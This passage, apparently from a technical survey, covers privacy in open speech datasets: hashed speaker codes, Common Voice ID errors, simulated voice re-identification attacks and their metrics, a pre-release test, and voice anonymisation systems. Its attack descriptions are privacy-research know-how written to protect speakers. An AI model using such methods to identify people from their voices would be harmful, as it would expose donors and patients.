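The Spanish data protection authority and the European Data Protection Supervisor published *Introduction to the hash function as a personal data pseudonymisation technique* in 2019. According to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority and EDPS Release Guidance on Hashing for Data Pseudonymization*, the paper explains that identification becomes more likely when an attacker knows what kind of input produced the hashes, such as phone numbers from one Spanish operator. Spanish mobile numbers have nine digits and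 begin with 6 or 7, so an attacker has at most 200 million to try.

Warden doesn't name the hash function he used or say whether it depended on a secret. Omitting the name gives little protection, because only a few functions are in common use. A paid worker who recognised their own clips could identify it by hashing their ID with each function until one produced the code on the files. Warden's hash therefore removed the connection to worker IDs only if it used a secret or if outsiders can't list those IDs. This doesn't affect the volunteers, who made most of the recordings, because their codes were random from the start.

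### Keyed hashes, lookup tables and destroyed keys

A keyed hash mixes a secret key into the calculation, so an outsider with a list of worker IDs can't compute the matching codes. Cryptographers call the standard kind a message authentication code, or MAC. In *Key takeaways and insights from the EDPB Pseudonymisation Guidelines*, the law firm Stibbe describes MACs as stronger than simple hashing. A key of 32 random bytes has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so even a worker who knows their own ID and code can't find the key by trial and error.

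Some collectors add a "salt", a random number hashed together with the identifier. A published salt doesn't stop an attacker from testing guesses, because the attacker can add it to each guess. If the collector uses one secret salt for every speaker, it works roughly like a key, though a MAC is safer. A new salt for every clip would give each clip a different code, so the codes would no longer show which clips came from the same speaker.

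The drawback of a keyed hash is that someone has to guard the key for as long as returning speakers need to keep their codes. If the key leaks, anyone who has it can test guesses at the worker ID or email address behind every code, including those in old releases that can't be withdrawn. A project that makes several datasets should use a different key for each, or the same person will have the same code in all of them.

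With a lookup table, the collector assigns each speaker a random code and records which code belongs to whom. Outsiders can't work out a speaker's code, because it isn't calculated from anything about the person. The collector can also check each new code against the old ones and draw again if it is already taken. But the table lists everyone who took part, so anyone who steals it can identify the speakers directly, whereas someone who steals the key to a keyed function still has to guess the identifiers. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) accepts lookup tables as an alternative to keyed functions and encryption, but notes that they can require storing a lot of personal data securely, according to PPC Land's *European data regulators release updated pseudonymisation guidelines for 2025*.

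A collector can also use a keyed hash and then destroy the key. After that, nobody can test guesses, including the collector and anyone with a court order. The collector also can't use an email address to find a speaker's clips, and a speaker who returns will get a new code. These drawbacks would have mattered little for Speech Commands, because Warden could have kept the speaker codes stable by copying the published ones into each new version, and his site tried to stop volunteers from returning. But destroying the key achieves nothing if the original files stay in storage with the worker IDs in their names.

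Deleting the keys and tables doesn't automatically make the data anonymous in law. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation* (2025), which the Board put out for consultation, the remaining data must still meet the ordinary conditions for anonymity. A dataset of recognisable voices may not meet them.

Projects that give donors a withdrawal code need to make it different from the published speaker identifier. Otherwise, anyone who downloaded the dataset could have a stranger's recordings deleted. The project can instead publish a hash of the withdrawal code as the speaker identifier. When a donor later presents the code, the collector hashes it to find the right clips, without having to keep a lookup table or a key. The published hash must be long, because with only eight digits, an attacker could take just a few seconds to find a code that produces the same hash, and that code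 would work even if it wasn't the donor's own.

### One speaker under several codes

Mozilla Common Voice publishes every clip with a "client ID", which it defines as a "hashed UUID of a given user". A UUID is a long identifier that software usually generates at random, so guessing one is not a serious threat. The release-preparation tool, *common-voice-bundler*, hashes the IDs before the clips are split into training and test sets. The weakness is that a client ID represents an account or a visit rather than a person.

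People with a profile keep one client ID, while those without one get a new ID for each session, according to a reply in the thread that PKlumpp started. Some people also have several accounts. In another thread, *Mozilla Common Voice Speakers ID*, a developer who had listened to English and French clips suspected that some of the different IDs belonged to the same people. Someone replied that speakers who hadn't logged in might easily get a different ID for each recording, rather than for each session, which would leave their clips with hardly any grouping by speaker.

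This weakens the separation between training and test sets, because software treats a person with two codes as two people. Nobody outside Mozilla can tell how often this happens. One forum user counted the clips in the French part of version 7.0 that had neither age nor gender, details that only people with a profile can give. These clips made up 21% of the training set (79,057 of 379,102) but 86% of the test set (13,716 of 15,942). Some people with a profile also leave both fields blank, so the figures are only an upper limit on guest recordings. But if most of the test set comes from guests, an unknown number of them may also be in the training set under another code.

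Users in both threads asked Mozilla to mark which clips came from guests. This would help developers and reveal almost nothing to an attacker, so it seems better than requiring everyone to log in, which one contributor called "completely unreasonable". Mandatory accounts would also link every speaker's voice to an email address.

### Several speakers under one code

The opposite mistake happens when people share a device or an account. A student might record ten sentences, then hand the phone to a friend. In *Quantifying and Reducing Speaker Heterogeneity within the Common Voice Corpus*, Zhang, Farhadipour and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in reviewer-approved recordings from versions 17 to 21, covering 76 languages.

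They took the last recording under each client ID as a reference and used speaker verification software to compare it with the others under that ID. They left out IDs with a single recording. They also left out recordings of fewer than three words, because the software makes many mistakes on very short clips. That gave 9.2 million pairs, each scored for how similar the two voices were.

A low score can result from a different speaker, a bad microphone or background noise. Common Voice has no record of who spoke, so five of the researchers listened to 2,280 pairs of recordings without seeing the scores and judged whether the voices were the same. They chose 30 pairs from each language, spread evenly over six ranges of scores. From their answers, they estimated that a listener was equally likely to say "same speaker" or "different speaker" at a score of 0.354. They treated recordings below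 that score as probably coming from someone else.

On average across the languages, 3.5% of recordings fell below the threshold. The median was 1.6%, and the range was from almost none in Armenian to 21.8% in Taiwanese Southern Min. For about 8% of client IDs (10,073 of 123,737), more than a tenth of the recordings were suspect.

These figures are rough. The listeners often didn't know the language, their agreement was only moderate, and in a second round of 150 pairs they never reached a unanimous verdict. The method would also flag the wrong person's recordings if the student's friend recorded the last sentence, because it would compare all the student's own clips with the friend's voice. It might not detect a switch between two sisters with similar voices. Still, the threshold is close to the 0.405 that suited the same software on an English test, so the listeners were probably not far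 wrong.

Zhang and colleagues report that in an earlier effort, Hintz and Siegert looked only at client IDs with more than 100 recordings and removed 3,387 of 15,180, or 22%. This figure isn't comparable with the 3.5% of recordings because Hintz and Siegert removed the whole ID whenever it looked mixed.

Client IDs that appear in more than one language are another source of mistakes. In *TidyVoice*, Farhadipour, Marquenie and colleagues (2026) checked 4,907 such IDs and concluded that 433, about 9%, probably belonged to different people in each language.

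Mixed codes matter for privacy as well as for research. If two housemates share a code and one asks for deletion, the collector must either delete the other's recordings too or tell the voices apart. A recording site could prevent many of these cases with a button marked "Someone else is recording now", which would start a new code. This would take one extra click, and nobody would have to give a name.

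### What grouped clips give an attacker

A stable code links all of a speaker's clips, and more speech makes a voice easier to match. The clips in Speech Commands last a second or less, but speaker codes let an attacker sort the 105,829 single-word clips into 2,618 groups, which average about 40 clips and up to 40 seconds each. A full session of 135 words can last more than two minutes. In Common Voice, the average Scottish speaker has about 22 minutes of linked recordings.

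The code also means that if a colleague recognises a speaker in one clip, or the speaker accidentally says a name in one, every other clip with that code can be linked to the same person, along with any age and accent the speaker gave.

Speaker codes are also well suited to training voice-matching software, which needs many clips from many labelled people. A developer asked about doing this in *Speaker IDs for Speaker Identification Model*, another thread on Mozilla's forum, and promised not to identify anyone in Common Voice. The Common Voice team said it would have to ask its lawyers about the exact limits, but encouraged users to avoid anything that identifies contributors "through matching and grouping their separate contributed clips". By that standard, even repairing the client IDs is questionable, because it requires comparing voices.

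Farhadipour and colleagues nevertheless cleaned the client IDs and used them to build a public dataset for speaker verification, with more than 212,000 speakers in 81 languages. Training on part of it cut the equal error rate of their best system from 2.74% to 0.35% on speakers it hadn't heard before. In Odia, an Indian language, the rate fell from 29.51% to 0.87%. The test was easier than real life because the cleaning had already removed clips that similar software found hard to match. But the rate also fell on recordings of online conversations, from 2.97% to 1.60%. The software's poor performance in less-studied languages used to give their speakers some accidental protection, which their own donated recordings have helped to remove.

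Changing every speaker's code in each release wouldn't undo the grouping. The new release would still contain the old clips, so anyone with both versions could match the identical files and link the old codes to the new ones.

Publishing no speaker codes would help more, but how much depends on the recordings. Software can regroup five-second sentences by voice quite well, as the comparison of 9.2 million pairs showed, but does poorly with single words. Leaving out the codes would therefore protect speakers in Speech Commands better than those in Common Voice. In both datasets, an attacker who has a named recording of someone could still compare it with each clip, because neither hashing nor removing the codes changes the voice.

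## Testing whether a recording can be matched to a person

Before releasing a dataset, collectors can simulate an attack by trying to match its voices to named people. The result depends on how many voices they have to search, how much speech each person contributed, and what they count as a success. The usual measure, the equal error rate (EER), does not always show when some people are easy to identify.

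### How the attack works

An attacker first gathers recordings of people they can name, from podcasts, videos or phone calls. Software then compares the embeddings of these recordings with those of the released clips and lists the pairs that score above a threshold. The tools are free, including ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used network for computing embeddings that is available online already trained. Named recordings of celebrities are easy to find. VoxCeleb, a research collection of interviews from YouTube, has about 1.28 million clips of more than 7,000 people. Named recordings of ordinary people are harder to find, because many post none, use a nickname or share a channel.

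Some attackers want to find a particular person, such as a former partner. Others try to identify as many speakers in the dataset as they can, which privacy researchers call a marketer attack.

Searching a dataset for known people is much harder than comparing two clips. A bank that checks a caller's voice makes one comparison, so it may tolerate software that wrongly matches 1% of strangers. A marketer with 1,000 named voices and a dataset of 1,000 speakers makes a million comparisons, so the same software would produce about 10,000 false matches and at most 1,000 true ones. The marketer therefore has to set a much stricter threshold, which will miss some of the right people.

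### An experiment on speech without names

Wiepert, Malin and colleagues (2024), in *Reidentification of Participants in Shared Clinical Data Sets*, simulated a marketer attack on unaltered speech, using no information about the speakers except their voices. They computed embeddings with ECAPA-TDNN and passed them to a classifier that estimates how much more likely it is that two recordings come from one person than from two. To set the threshold, they weighted a false match 100 times as heavily as a missed one and assumed that one comparison in 1,000 would be between two recordings of the same speaker.

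Their first experiment used VoxCeleb. The attacker had recordings labeled with the names of 1,000 to 7,205 people, and the "released" dataset had one recording each from 150 to 1,000 people. Only five people were in both groups, because the researchers thought few patients in a shared medical dataset would also have recordings under their names that an attacker could find. They repeated each test 50 times with different speakers.

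| Comparisons | False matches per true match | Matches that were right |
|---|---|---|
| About 100,000 | 0.02 | 98% |
| 3 million | About 1 | About 50% |
| 6 million | 1.41 | 41% |

The last column is calculated from the one before it. With 1.41 false matches for every true one, the share of correct matches is 1 / (1 + 1.41), or 41%. The attack found about two of the five people in both the smallest and the largest searches, but false matches increased by roughly one for every 2.5 million comparisons.

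Wiepert and colleagues conclude that the practical risk is low when the search is large enough. That seems too optimistic, because in the largest search the attacker still got about five matches, two of them right. A person could listen to all five in a few minutes and probably discard some of the wrong ones, but the researchers did not test this.

The 41% also depends on the assumption that only five people were in both groups. If 50 of the 1,000 speakers had named recordings online and the attack still found two-fifths of them, it would produce about 20 true matches and three false ones, so 87% of its matches would be correct. When the researchers put every speaker in both groups, fewer than one match in 100 was wrong, even with six million comparisons.

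However, ECAPA-TDNN had been trained on most of the VoxCeleb recordings, which exaggerates the risk because the model would recognize these voices more accurately than a stranger's.

### What people say in the recording

The second experiment used recordings of 941 people from speech assessments at the Mayo Clinic, nearly all with some speech abnormality. The attacker had named recordings of up to 500 people and tried to find five of them among 55 unnamed speakers. When both sets contained repeated sentences, there were 0.54 false matches per true match, so about 65% of matches were right. The results for other tasks depended on what the attacker had for comparison. This table gives the false matches per true match, with the share of right matches in brackets:

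| Unnamed recording | Attacker has sentences | Attacker has the same task |
|---|---|---|
| Single words, such as "catapult" | 0.72 (58%) | 2.02 (33%) |
| "Puh-tuh-kuh", repeated | 0.85 (54%) | 0.35 (74%) |
| One syllable, repeated quickly | 8 (11%) | 1.17 (46%) |
| A long "aaaah" | 98.5 (1%) | 0.39 (72%) |

A recording of a long vowel was easy to match to other long vowels but almost useless to an attacker who had only sentences. Wiepert and colleagues suggest that differences between voices are easier to detect in long vowels because these sounds vary less with wording and emphasis. They advise that vowels are safer to share if nobody has published a comparable set. Muller and colleagues note that some of their own recordings do not meet this condition, because approved researchers can already get similar vowels from another collection.

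The result for single words suggests some risk that recordings in Speech Commands could be matched to their speakers, although "catapult" gives software more speech to analyze than "yes". These figures aren't comparable with the VoxCeleb ones because the Mayo Clinic recordings were shorter and fewer, and the researchers used a more lenient threshold, which allows more false matches.

### Why small searches are dangerous

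The expected number of false matches is roughly

*f* × *K* × *U*

where *f* is the rate of false matches per comparison, *K* the number of named voices and *U* the number of released voices. True matches can't exceed the number of people who are in both groups. As a search grows, false matches can therefore swamp the true ones, but in a small search there are hardly any false matches to hide among.

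Wiepert and colleagues recommend sharing larger datasets for this reason, which helps against a marketer but much less against someone looking for one person. An attacker with a single named voice needs only 99,724 comparisons to search all of English Common Voice. At the false-match rate in the VoxCeleb experiment, that search would produce 0.04 false matches on average. The real number would probably be higher because the network had not trained on these voices, but this attacker would need relatively few comparisons to search even the largest open speech dataset.

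Attackers can also narrow a search by using what they know about the speakers. If half the people in each group are women, comparing women only with women and men only with men halves the number of comparisons. An attacker looking only for men needs a quarter of the original comparisons. If a donor announces on social media that they have recorded for a particular project, the attacker has only one named voice to compare.

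A voice search engine could make marketer attacks routine. Companies have already scraped billions of photographs to build search engines for faces. If someone did the same with voices, a user who looked up an unknown caller might find a clip from a medical study without intending to identify a patient.

### How CANDOR used the test

Muller and colleagues used this method to help decide what to publish about CANDOR, their collection of dysarthric speech. Four of their records describe one person each. Anyone with access to a clinic's patient list could identify such a person from the description alone, which gives the country, the illness, the clinic and the date of the agreement.

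The researchers tested the recordings of three of the four people and have not yet assessed the fourth. Against about 2,300 other speakers, only 1.7% to 14% of the matches were right for two of the people, but 82% were right for the third. They don't know why the third person was easier to match. The voice may be unusual, or the software may have recognised the microphone or the room, and one case is not enough to tell. They doubt that the illness explains it, because an earlier study of more than 3,800 people with speech disorders found those with dysarthria about as easy to recognise as healthy speakers.

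When the attacker had only one candidate, nearly all matches were right. This is close to true by definition, since any match is correct if the only candidate is the right person. Muller and colleagues conclude that the size of the search determines the risk, but their figures only partly support this. The VoxCeleb attack was right 98% of the time in a search of more than 100,000 comparisons, so a pool of 2,300 speakers doesn't explain why matches for one person were right only 1.7% of the time. The recordings and the threshold probably matter too. A collector can't assume that a large pool protects any particular speaker.

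CANDOR's audio was already closed to redistribution, so the test affected other material. Muller and colleagues published only these people's language and type of illness, and moved the institution, country and dates to a restricted register. They also excluded "per-patient adapters", small add-ons that tune a speech model to one patient, from their planned releases. These precautions are sensible but hard to apply consistently, and the paper still reveals elsewhere which organisation recorded one of the four.

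### Linkability

Linkability, the chance that the attacker's best match is the right speaker, is simpler to compare across datasets than a count of matches, because it needs no threshold. For a released recording and *N* named speakers, it is

Pr[ *s*(*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*) > *s*(*xᵢ*, *yⱼ*) for every *j* ≠ *i* ]

Here *xᵢ* is the embedding of a released recording from speaker *i*, *yᵢ* is the embedding of that speaker's named recordings, *yⱼ* is the embedding of another named speaker, and *s* is the similarity score. Random guessing would give 1/*N*.

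In *Legally validated evaluation framework for voice anonymization*, Vauquier, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker could match English recordings from Common Voice to their speakers. With one unaltered recording, the attacker chose the correct speaker 82% of the time among 20 speakers and 35% of the time among 10,000, where guessing would succeed 0.01% of the time. When the attacker averaged the embeddings of several recordings from the same speaker, linkability reached about 95%.

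The named recordings in this test also came from Common Voice. Many speakers had probably used the same microphone in the same room for both sets of recordings, which makes matching easier than it would be if the named recordings came from a podcast. Šterns, Bäckstrom and colleagues (2026), in *Linkage-Based Adversarial Framework for Voice Privacy Evaluation*, recommend that testers treat matching a released recording to a social media account as a different threat from finding all of one person's recordings within a dataset.

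### Singling out

Singling out, another of the risks in the 2014 European guidance, can harm people even if nobody learns their names. To measure this risk, Vauquier and colleagues adapted a method from database research in which an attacker writes a rule and succeeds if exactly one record matches it.

Sometimes this works by luck. Suppose there are 365 people in a database and the rule is "born on 15 March". On average one person satisfies it, but there might be none, or three. If each of *n* records satisfies a rule with probability 1/*n*, the chance that one particular record satisfies it and the others don't is (1/*n*)(1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ⁻¹. Any of the *n* records could be that one, so the chance of isolating exactly one is

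*n* × (1/*n*) × (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ⁻¹

An attacker relying on luck succeeds 50% of the time with two records, 38% with 20 and 37% with 1,000. The rate approaches 1/*e*, about 0.37, as the number of records grows, so a result near 37% means the attacker did no better than luck.

For speech, a recording passes if it scores above a threshold when compared with one named voice. The tester first sets the threshold on separate recordings so that, on average, one speaker in *n* passes. The attack succeeds if exactly one speaker in the dataset passes, even if it is the wrong speaker. This fits the legal idea of isolating a record, but it makes the result harder to interpret than that of a linkability test.

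The two measures can also give conflicting results. With one unaltered recording per speaker, the singling-out rate in Common Voice ranged from 38% to 57%, depending on the size of the dataset. A collector who saw only the 38% might think an attacker could do no better than chance, even though an attacker could still pick the right name out of 10,000 about a third of the time.

With plenty of speech from each person, recordings can be matched to speakers with little doubt. In *VoxTubeS*, Zhang, Lu and Yamagishi (2026) tested English recordings from YouTube before releasing altered versions of them. With 30 unaltered recordings from each of 1,000 speakers, linkability and singling out were both 100%.

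Vauquier and colleagues report that the French data protection authority has validated both measures. They say the acceptable level of risk still depends on how the data will be used, so the validation doesn't set a fixed threshold for collectors to meet.

### What the equal error rate hides

The equal error rate (EER) suits its original use in systems that verify people's claimed identities. It is a poor measure of privacy, partly because it hardly changes with the number of people an attacker has to search. In the Common Voice test, the EER stayed between about 10% and 20% while linkability for a single recording fell from 82% to 35%.

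It also averages over all speakers. Imagine a dataset of 100 speakers in which the software can't tell 99 of the voices apart. The other speaker, Ana, has a distinctive voice. Her recordings always score 0.9 with each other and below 0.3 with anyone else's, while all other pairs of recordings get random scores between 0.4 and 0.6.

A tester compares one released recording from each of 100 speakers with one named recording from each, giving 100 same-speaker pairs and 9,900 different-speaker pairs. With the threshold near 0.5, the software misses about half of the same-speaker pairs and wrongly matches about half of the others. The equal error rate (EER) is 49%, almost the same as guessing, but anyone with a named recording of one of the speakers, Ana, can find her released recording every time.

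Average linkability would also hide the risk to Ana. The attacker identifies her and, by luck, about one of the other 99 speakers, so linkability is 2%, compared with 1% for guessing. Only a separate result for each speaker would show that Ana is completely exposed.

In *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization*, Dufour, Magron and colleagues (2026) measured the risk for each of 4,949 Common Voice speakers. They tried to find each speaker in pools of 11 sizes, from 21 to 22,024 people, and drew five pools of each size, for a total of 55 attempts per speaker. They repeated the test with three attackers and with one, three and five recordings per speaker. All the released voices had been altered, but the method works equally well on unaltered ones. Its weakness is that it averages each speaker's score over all the pool sizes, so someone who is easy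 to find among 21 people but not among 22,024 gets a middling score.

### Measuring disclosure in bits

Several recent proposals measure how much an attacker learns, even when the best match is wrong. If the right speaker comes second among 10,000, the attacker hasn't identified them but has only a few people left to check. Bäckström, Vali and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Disclosure of Similarity Rank in Speech and Language Processing*, count this with similarity rank disclosure. They rank the named speakers by similarity to each recording and record where the right one comes. If the right speaker comes in position *k* with probability *pₖ*, then seeing a speaker in that position discloses

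log₂(*N* × *pₖ*) bits

Each bit of information disclosed doubles the probability that a given speaker is the right one. Bäckström and colleagues found that in unaltered speech, speaker embeddings disclosed the most, followed by the sounds people make, their choice of words and their pitch, all of which helped to identify them. Longer recordings disclosed more, up to a limit set by how much speech labelled with speakers' names the attacker had.

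Chandra, Pettenò and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure*, applied this measure to 40 speakers reading audiobooks. With unaltered speech, the right speaker ranked first 56.6% of the time, so a first-place match disclosed log₂(40 × 0.566), or 4.5 bits. Identifying one person among 40 with certainty requires 5.3 bits. They also compared two systems for altering voices. Both had an equal error rate (EER) of about 41%, but the attacker's first choice was right 5% of the time with the first system and 69% with the second. The researchers suspect that the second system had left the reference recordings unaltered, which made the usual verification test unfairly hard for the attacker.

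Rank doesn't show whether the top speaker scored slightly or far above the runner-up. Local Information Disclosure, which Šterns, Drossos and colleagues proposed in *Goodbye Equal Error Rate, Hello Local Information Disclosure* (2026), instead converts the scores into the attacker's confidence in each named speaker, then measures in bits how much a single recording has changed that confidence.

Ana's recording raises the attacker's confidence that she is the speaker from 1% to nearly 100%, which is about 6.6 bits. The largest rank disclosure doesn't reflect her risk. It is only log₂(100 × 0.02), or one bit, because the right speaker comes first for 2% of recordings in her dataset.

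Šterns and colleagues found that some voice-altering systems with an equal error rate (EER) of 48% still disclosed one bit of information about the speaker's identity in the worst case. One bit doubles an attacker's chance of identifying the speaker, but among 1,000 speakers that chance only rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. The risk is greater if a dataset has many recordings of the same person, because an attacker can combine the information from each. Some of that information overlaps, so ten recordings would usually disclose less than ten times as much as one.

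### A test to run before release

Suppose a university laboratory has ten minutes of read sentences from each of 300 speakers, in 60 clips per speaker, and wants to know how exposed they would be. It could test them as follows:

1. Set the limit before seeing any results. The laboratory might decide that an attacker choosing among 1,000 voices must not be able to identify any speaker in more than 10% of attempts. It should also decide what to do if the dataset fails, such as altering the voices or vetting each user. Unaltered recordings of this length will probably fail, given the results from Common Voice.

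2. Collect named recordings to attack with. The laboratory could ask 50 of the speakers to record again on another day, using a different device. Splitting the existing clips into two groups is cheaper but overstates the risk, because both groups share a microphone. Either way, the laboratory should get explicit consent for the voice matching.

3. Choose at least two attackers, meaning two different networks for computing embeddings. Dufour and colleagues found that the most exposed speakers often changed when they switched networks. Each network must work well in the language of the dataset, or its failures will look like privacy. The EER is useful for checking this: it should be low on ordinary speech in that language.

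4. Choose the pool sizes. A pool of 20 represents an attacker who knows which department the speaker works in. To represent someone searching the release for one voice, the laboratory can compare a named recording with all 300 speakers. For a marketer, it can add voices from public datasets to make a pool of 1,000 or more, in the same language and with a similar mix of men and women.

5. Choose how much speech the attacker gets. The laboratory should test a single clip and all 60 clips together. The second result matters more if it plans to publish speaker codes.

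6. Calculate a result for each speaker and report the worst. Suppose the attacker never identifies 45 of the 50 volunteers but always identifies the other five. The average is 10%, which looks acceptable, but five people have no protection. About 30 of the 300 speakers are probably in the same position, and the laboratory doesn't know who most of them are.

7. Make enough attempts. If an attacker fails to identify someone 20 times, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Showing that it is below 10% takes at least 29 failures in a row, each with a different recording and a newly drawn pool.

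8. Keep the similarity scores in a secure place. Šterns and colleagues point out that testers can apply new measures to old scores without needing the audio again. The scores describe only the attackers that the laboratory tried, however, so it should repeat the attack with the best software available before publishing each new version.

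## Changing the voice before release

Collectors can disguise speakers' voices before publishing the recordings. The methods range from shifting a few frequencies to replacing the recording with a synthetic voice reading the transcript. In general, methods that discard more of the original sound hide the speaker better but preserve less of how that person talks.

### Shifting the resonances of the voice

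A voiced sound starts as a buzz in the larynx, which sets the pitch. The throat and mouth then strengthen some frequencies, called formants, and weaken others (Haire, Iravantchi and colleagues, 2026, *SafeSpeaker*). Formant positions depend on the vowel and on the size and shape of the speaker's vocal tract, so moving them makes the speaker sound like someone else.

The McAdams method moves formants using arithmetic alone, without any trained model. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026) describe how it works:

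1. The software cuts the recording into short frames and fits a filter to each, which separates the resonances from the buzz.
2. It expresses each resonance as an angle φ between 0 and π, where π stands for the highest frequency the recording can hold.
3. It replaces φ with φ^α, where α is a random number between 0.5 and 0.9, drawn afresh for each clip.
4. It rebuilds the sound from the moved resonances and the original buzz.

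Raising an angle to a power α between 0 and 1 pulls it towards 1 radian, which corresponds to about 2,500 hertz in a recording with 16,000 samples a second. If α is 0.8, a resonance at 500 hertz rises to about 690 hertz, and one at 3,500 hertz falls to about 3,280 hertz.

Formant shifting works in any language and needs little computing power. Haire and colleagues run a similar method on a $3 chip placed between a microphone and a smart speaker. They accept some loss of naturalness because only a machine has to understand the result. But shifting formants leaves the speaker's pitch, rhythm and choice of sounds largely intact, so an attacker still has many cues for identifying the speaker.

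### Converting one voice into another

Voice conversion separates a recording into the words, the way they were spoken and the speaker's identity, then replaces the identity. The VoicePrivacy Challenge, a series of competitions for voice anonymisation systems, provides several reference systems for entrants to beat, including B3 and B5, which convert the voice in different ways.

B5 extracts the pitch curve from the original recording, along with a running description of the speech sounds computed by part of a speech recogniser. This description still contains traces of the speaker, so B5 replaces each piece of it with the closest entry in a fixed list, which is too short to record both the sound and the fine details of who made it. B5 then chooses one of 247 voices learned from audiobook readers, and a neural network generates speech in that voice from the sounds and the pitch curve. B5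 never uses the original speaker embedding.

B3 converts the recording into a sequence of individual speech sounds and measures the length, pitch and loudness of each. It multiplies each sound's pitch and loudness by random factors between 0.6 and 1.4, so a sound at 200 hertz can end up between 120 and 280 hertz. Another network generates a speaker embedding, which B3 uses only if its cosine similarity to the original is below 0.7. A speech synthesiser then combines the new embedding with the sounds, their altered pitch and loudness, and their original lengths.

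B3 replaces the speaker's voice with an artificial one, whereas B5 uses a real person's voice. However, B3 keeps the original timing, which could still help identify the speaker because people differ in how long they hold their vowels and where they slow down.

### Having a machine read the transcript

The most drastic method transcribes the recording and gives the text to a speech synthesiser. The synthesiser never receives the original sound, so it can't copy the speaker's pitch or timing. One entry in the 2024 challenge combined OpenAI's Whisper with a synthesiser called VITS. According to *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026), this approach gave near-perfect anonymisation that year but did not preserve emotion.

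T24, one of the best entries in the 2026 challenge, is designed to restore the speaker's emotion. Zheng, Hua and Miao (2026) rebuilt it in *Restorable Multilingual Voice Anonymization via Audio Watermarking*. Whisper transcribes the speech while a second model computes a summary of the emotion. T24 uses this summary to find the 50 recordings closest in emotion in a bank of the same language, and picks one at random. A synthesiser then reads the transcript in the voice and emotion of that recording.

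If the recogniser transcribes "fifty" as "fifteen", the new voice will clearly say "fifteen", and nobody listening to the released clip will notice the error. A collector of read sentences can avoid this by using the text the volunteer was given. But then the volunteer contributes almost nothing to the finished clip, and the collector could have generated much the same audio without a recording.

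### One new voice per speaker or per clip?

A collector also has to decide how to assign the new voices:

| New voice | What it is good for | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One per speaker | Keeping a speaker's clips together, for example to train speech synthesisers or to separate training and test speakers | Recognising the speaker in one clip exposes all the others |
| A new one for each clip | Speech recognition, where variety helps and grouping matters less | A conversation sounds as if the speaker keeps changing |
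| The same one for everybody | Data in which only the words matter | A model trained on it hears only one voice |

If all of a speaker's clips are changed to the same new voice, the attacker may learn to recognise that voice instead of the original. Dufour and colleagues therefore used a different voice for each clip in their tests, to measure only what remained of the original speaker.

Giving each clip a different voice makes it harder to tell which clips came from the same speaker, but publishing a speaker code with each clip reveals this. An attacker can then combine the faint traces of the original speaker that remain in those clips. Collectors who change the voice for each clip should therefore keep the speaker codes private.

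### What the VoicePrivacy Challenge measures

The challenge began in 2020 and has run every two years since. Entrants alter the same recordings, and organisers measure how well an attacker can still match the speakers and how much useful information survives. The task has become harder each time:

| Edition | What systems had to preserve | Attacker | New voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Words, naturalness and intelligibility | Several, from ignorant to semi-informed | Per speaker |
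| 2022 | The same, plus intonation | Semi-informed | Per speaker |
| 2024 | Words and emotion | Semi-informed | Per clip, or one for everybody |
| 2026 | Words and emotion, in English or across four languages | Semi-informed, with extra training on about 9,000 hours of converted speech | Per clip, or one for everybody |

Since 2022, the organisers have ranked systems by usefulness within bands of privacy, so that a system can't win by producing useless noise that hides every speaker. In 2024 and 2026, the bands started at equal error rates (EERs) of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The 2024 edition drew 36 systems from 13 teams, and only six had an EER above 40%, according to *DP-VOXLET* (2026).

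The organisers measure how well the altered clips preserve the words by running a speech recogniser on them and calculating its word error rate. This is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. For emotion, they use software that classifies each clip as angry, happy, sad or neutral, and average its success rate over the four emotions, where guessing would give 25%.

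Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, in *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, give these results for the English reference systems:

| System | EER (higher is more private) | Word error rate | Emotions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered speech | 3.9% | 1.8% | 71% |
| McAdams | 4.7% | 10.0% | 53% |
| B3 | 16.9% | 4.3% | 35% |
| B5 | 21.3% | 4.4% | 38% |

McAdams is a poor choice for an open dataset because it multiplied the speech recogniser's errors by more than five and gave little protection against an attacker who had trained on its output. B3 and B5 protected speakers better but removed most of the emotion from the speech.

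Two of the multilingual reference systems show how much pitch, loudness and timing reveal about who is speaking. The systems are nearly identical, except that one keeps these features from the original speech and the other generates them from the text. Across French, Spanish, English and German, the second system hid speakers' identities better, with an equal error rate (EER) of 40.5% compared with 11.8% for the first. However, its speech had a word error rate of 22%, and emotion recognition was no better than guessing.

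T24 did far better in Zheng and colleagues' reconstruction. Its EER was also about 40%, but its word error rate was only 8.5%, compared with 4.9% for unaltered speech. Software recognised the right emotion 56% of the time, down from 79% before the voices were changed. Better recognisers and synthesisers have therefore made strong disguises much less damaging, at least in four languages with plenty of training data.

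### A mathematical limit on what the voice reveals

All these results depend on which attacker the organisers used. Differential privacy instead sets a limit that holds for every attacker, including those using software not yet written. *Can We Share Speech Data With Differential Privacy?* (Tsaprazlis, Varsamis and colleagues, 2026) applies the local version, which adds the protection to each speaker's data before release.

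A random procedure *A* satisfies local differential privacy with budget ε if, for any two inputs *x* and *x′* and any set *S* of possible outputs,

Pr[ *A*(*x*) ∈ *S* ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[ *A*(*x′*) ∈ *S* ]

In other words, no output can be more than e^ε times as likely for one speaker as for another. Suppose an attacker thinks two people are equally likely to have made a recording. If ε is 1, the released voice can shift the odds to at most 2.7 to 1, so the attacker can be no more than 73% sure. If ε is 4, the limit is about 55 to 1, or 98%. If ε is 100, the limit is a 44-digit number to 1, so the guarantee offers effectively no protection.

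Tsaprazlis and colleagues transcribe each recording with Whisper, then synthesise speech from the transcript in a voice set by a speaker embedding. The synthesiser receives only the transcript and the embedding from the original recording, so the new voice is private if the embedding is. They tried two ways of making the embedding private.

#### Adding noise

The first method adds enough random noise to the embedding to hide the difference between the two most different voices possible. Tsaprazlis and colleagues cap the length of each embedding at 18.5, so two embeddings can be at most 37 apart. Because each embedding has 2,048 numbers, the average length of the noise is 2,048 × 37 / ε. At ε = 4 that is about 19,000, roughly a thousand times the length of the longest embedding, so almost nothing of the voice remains.

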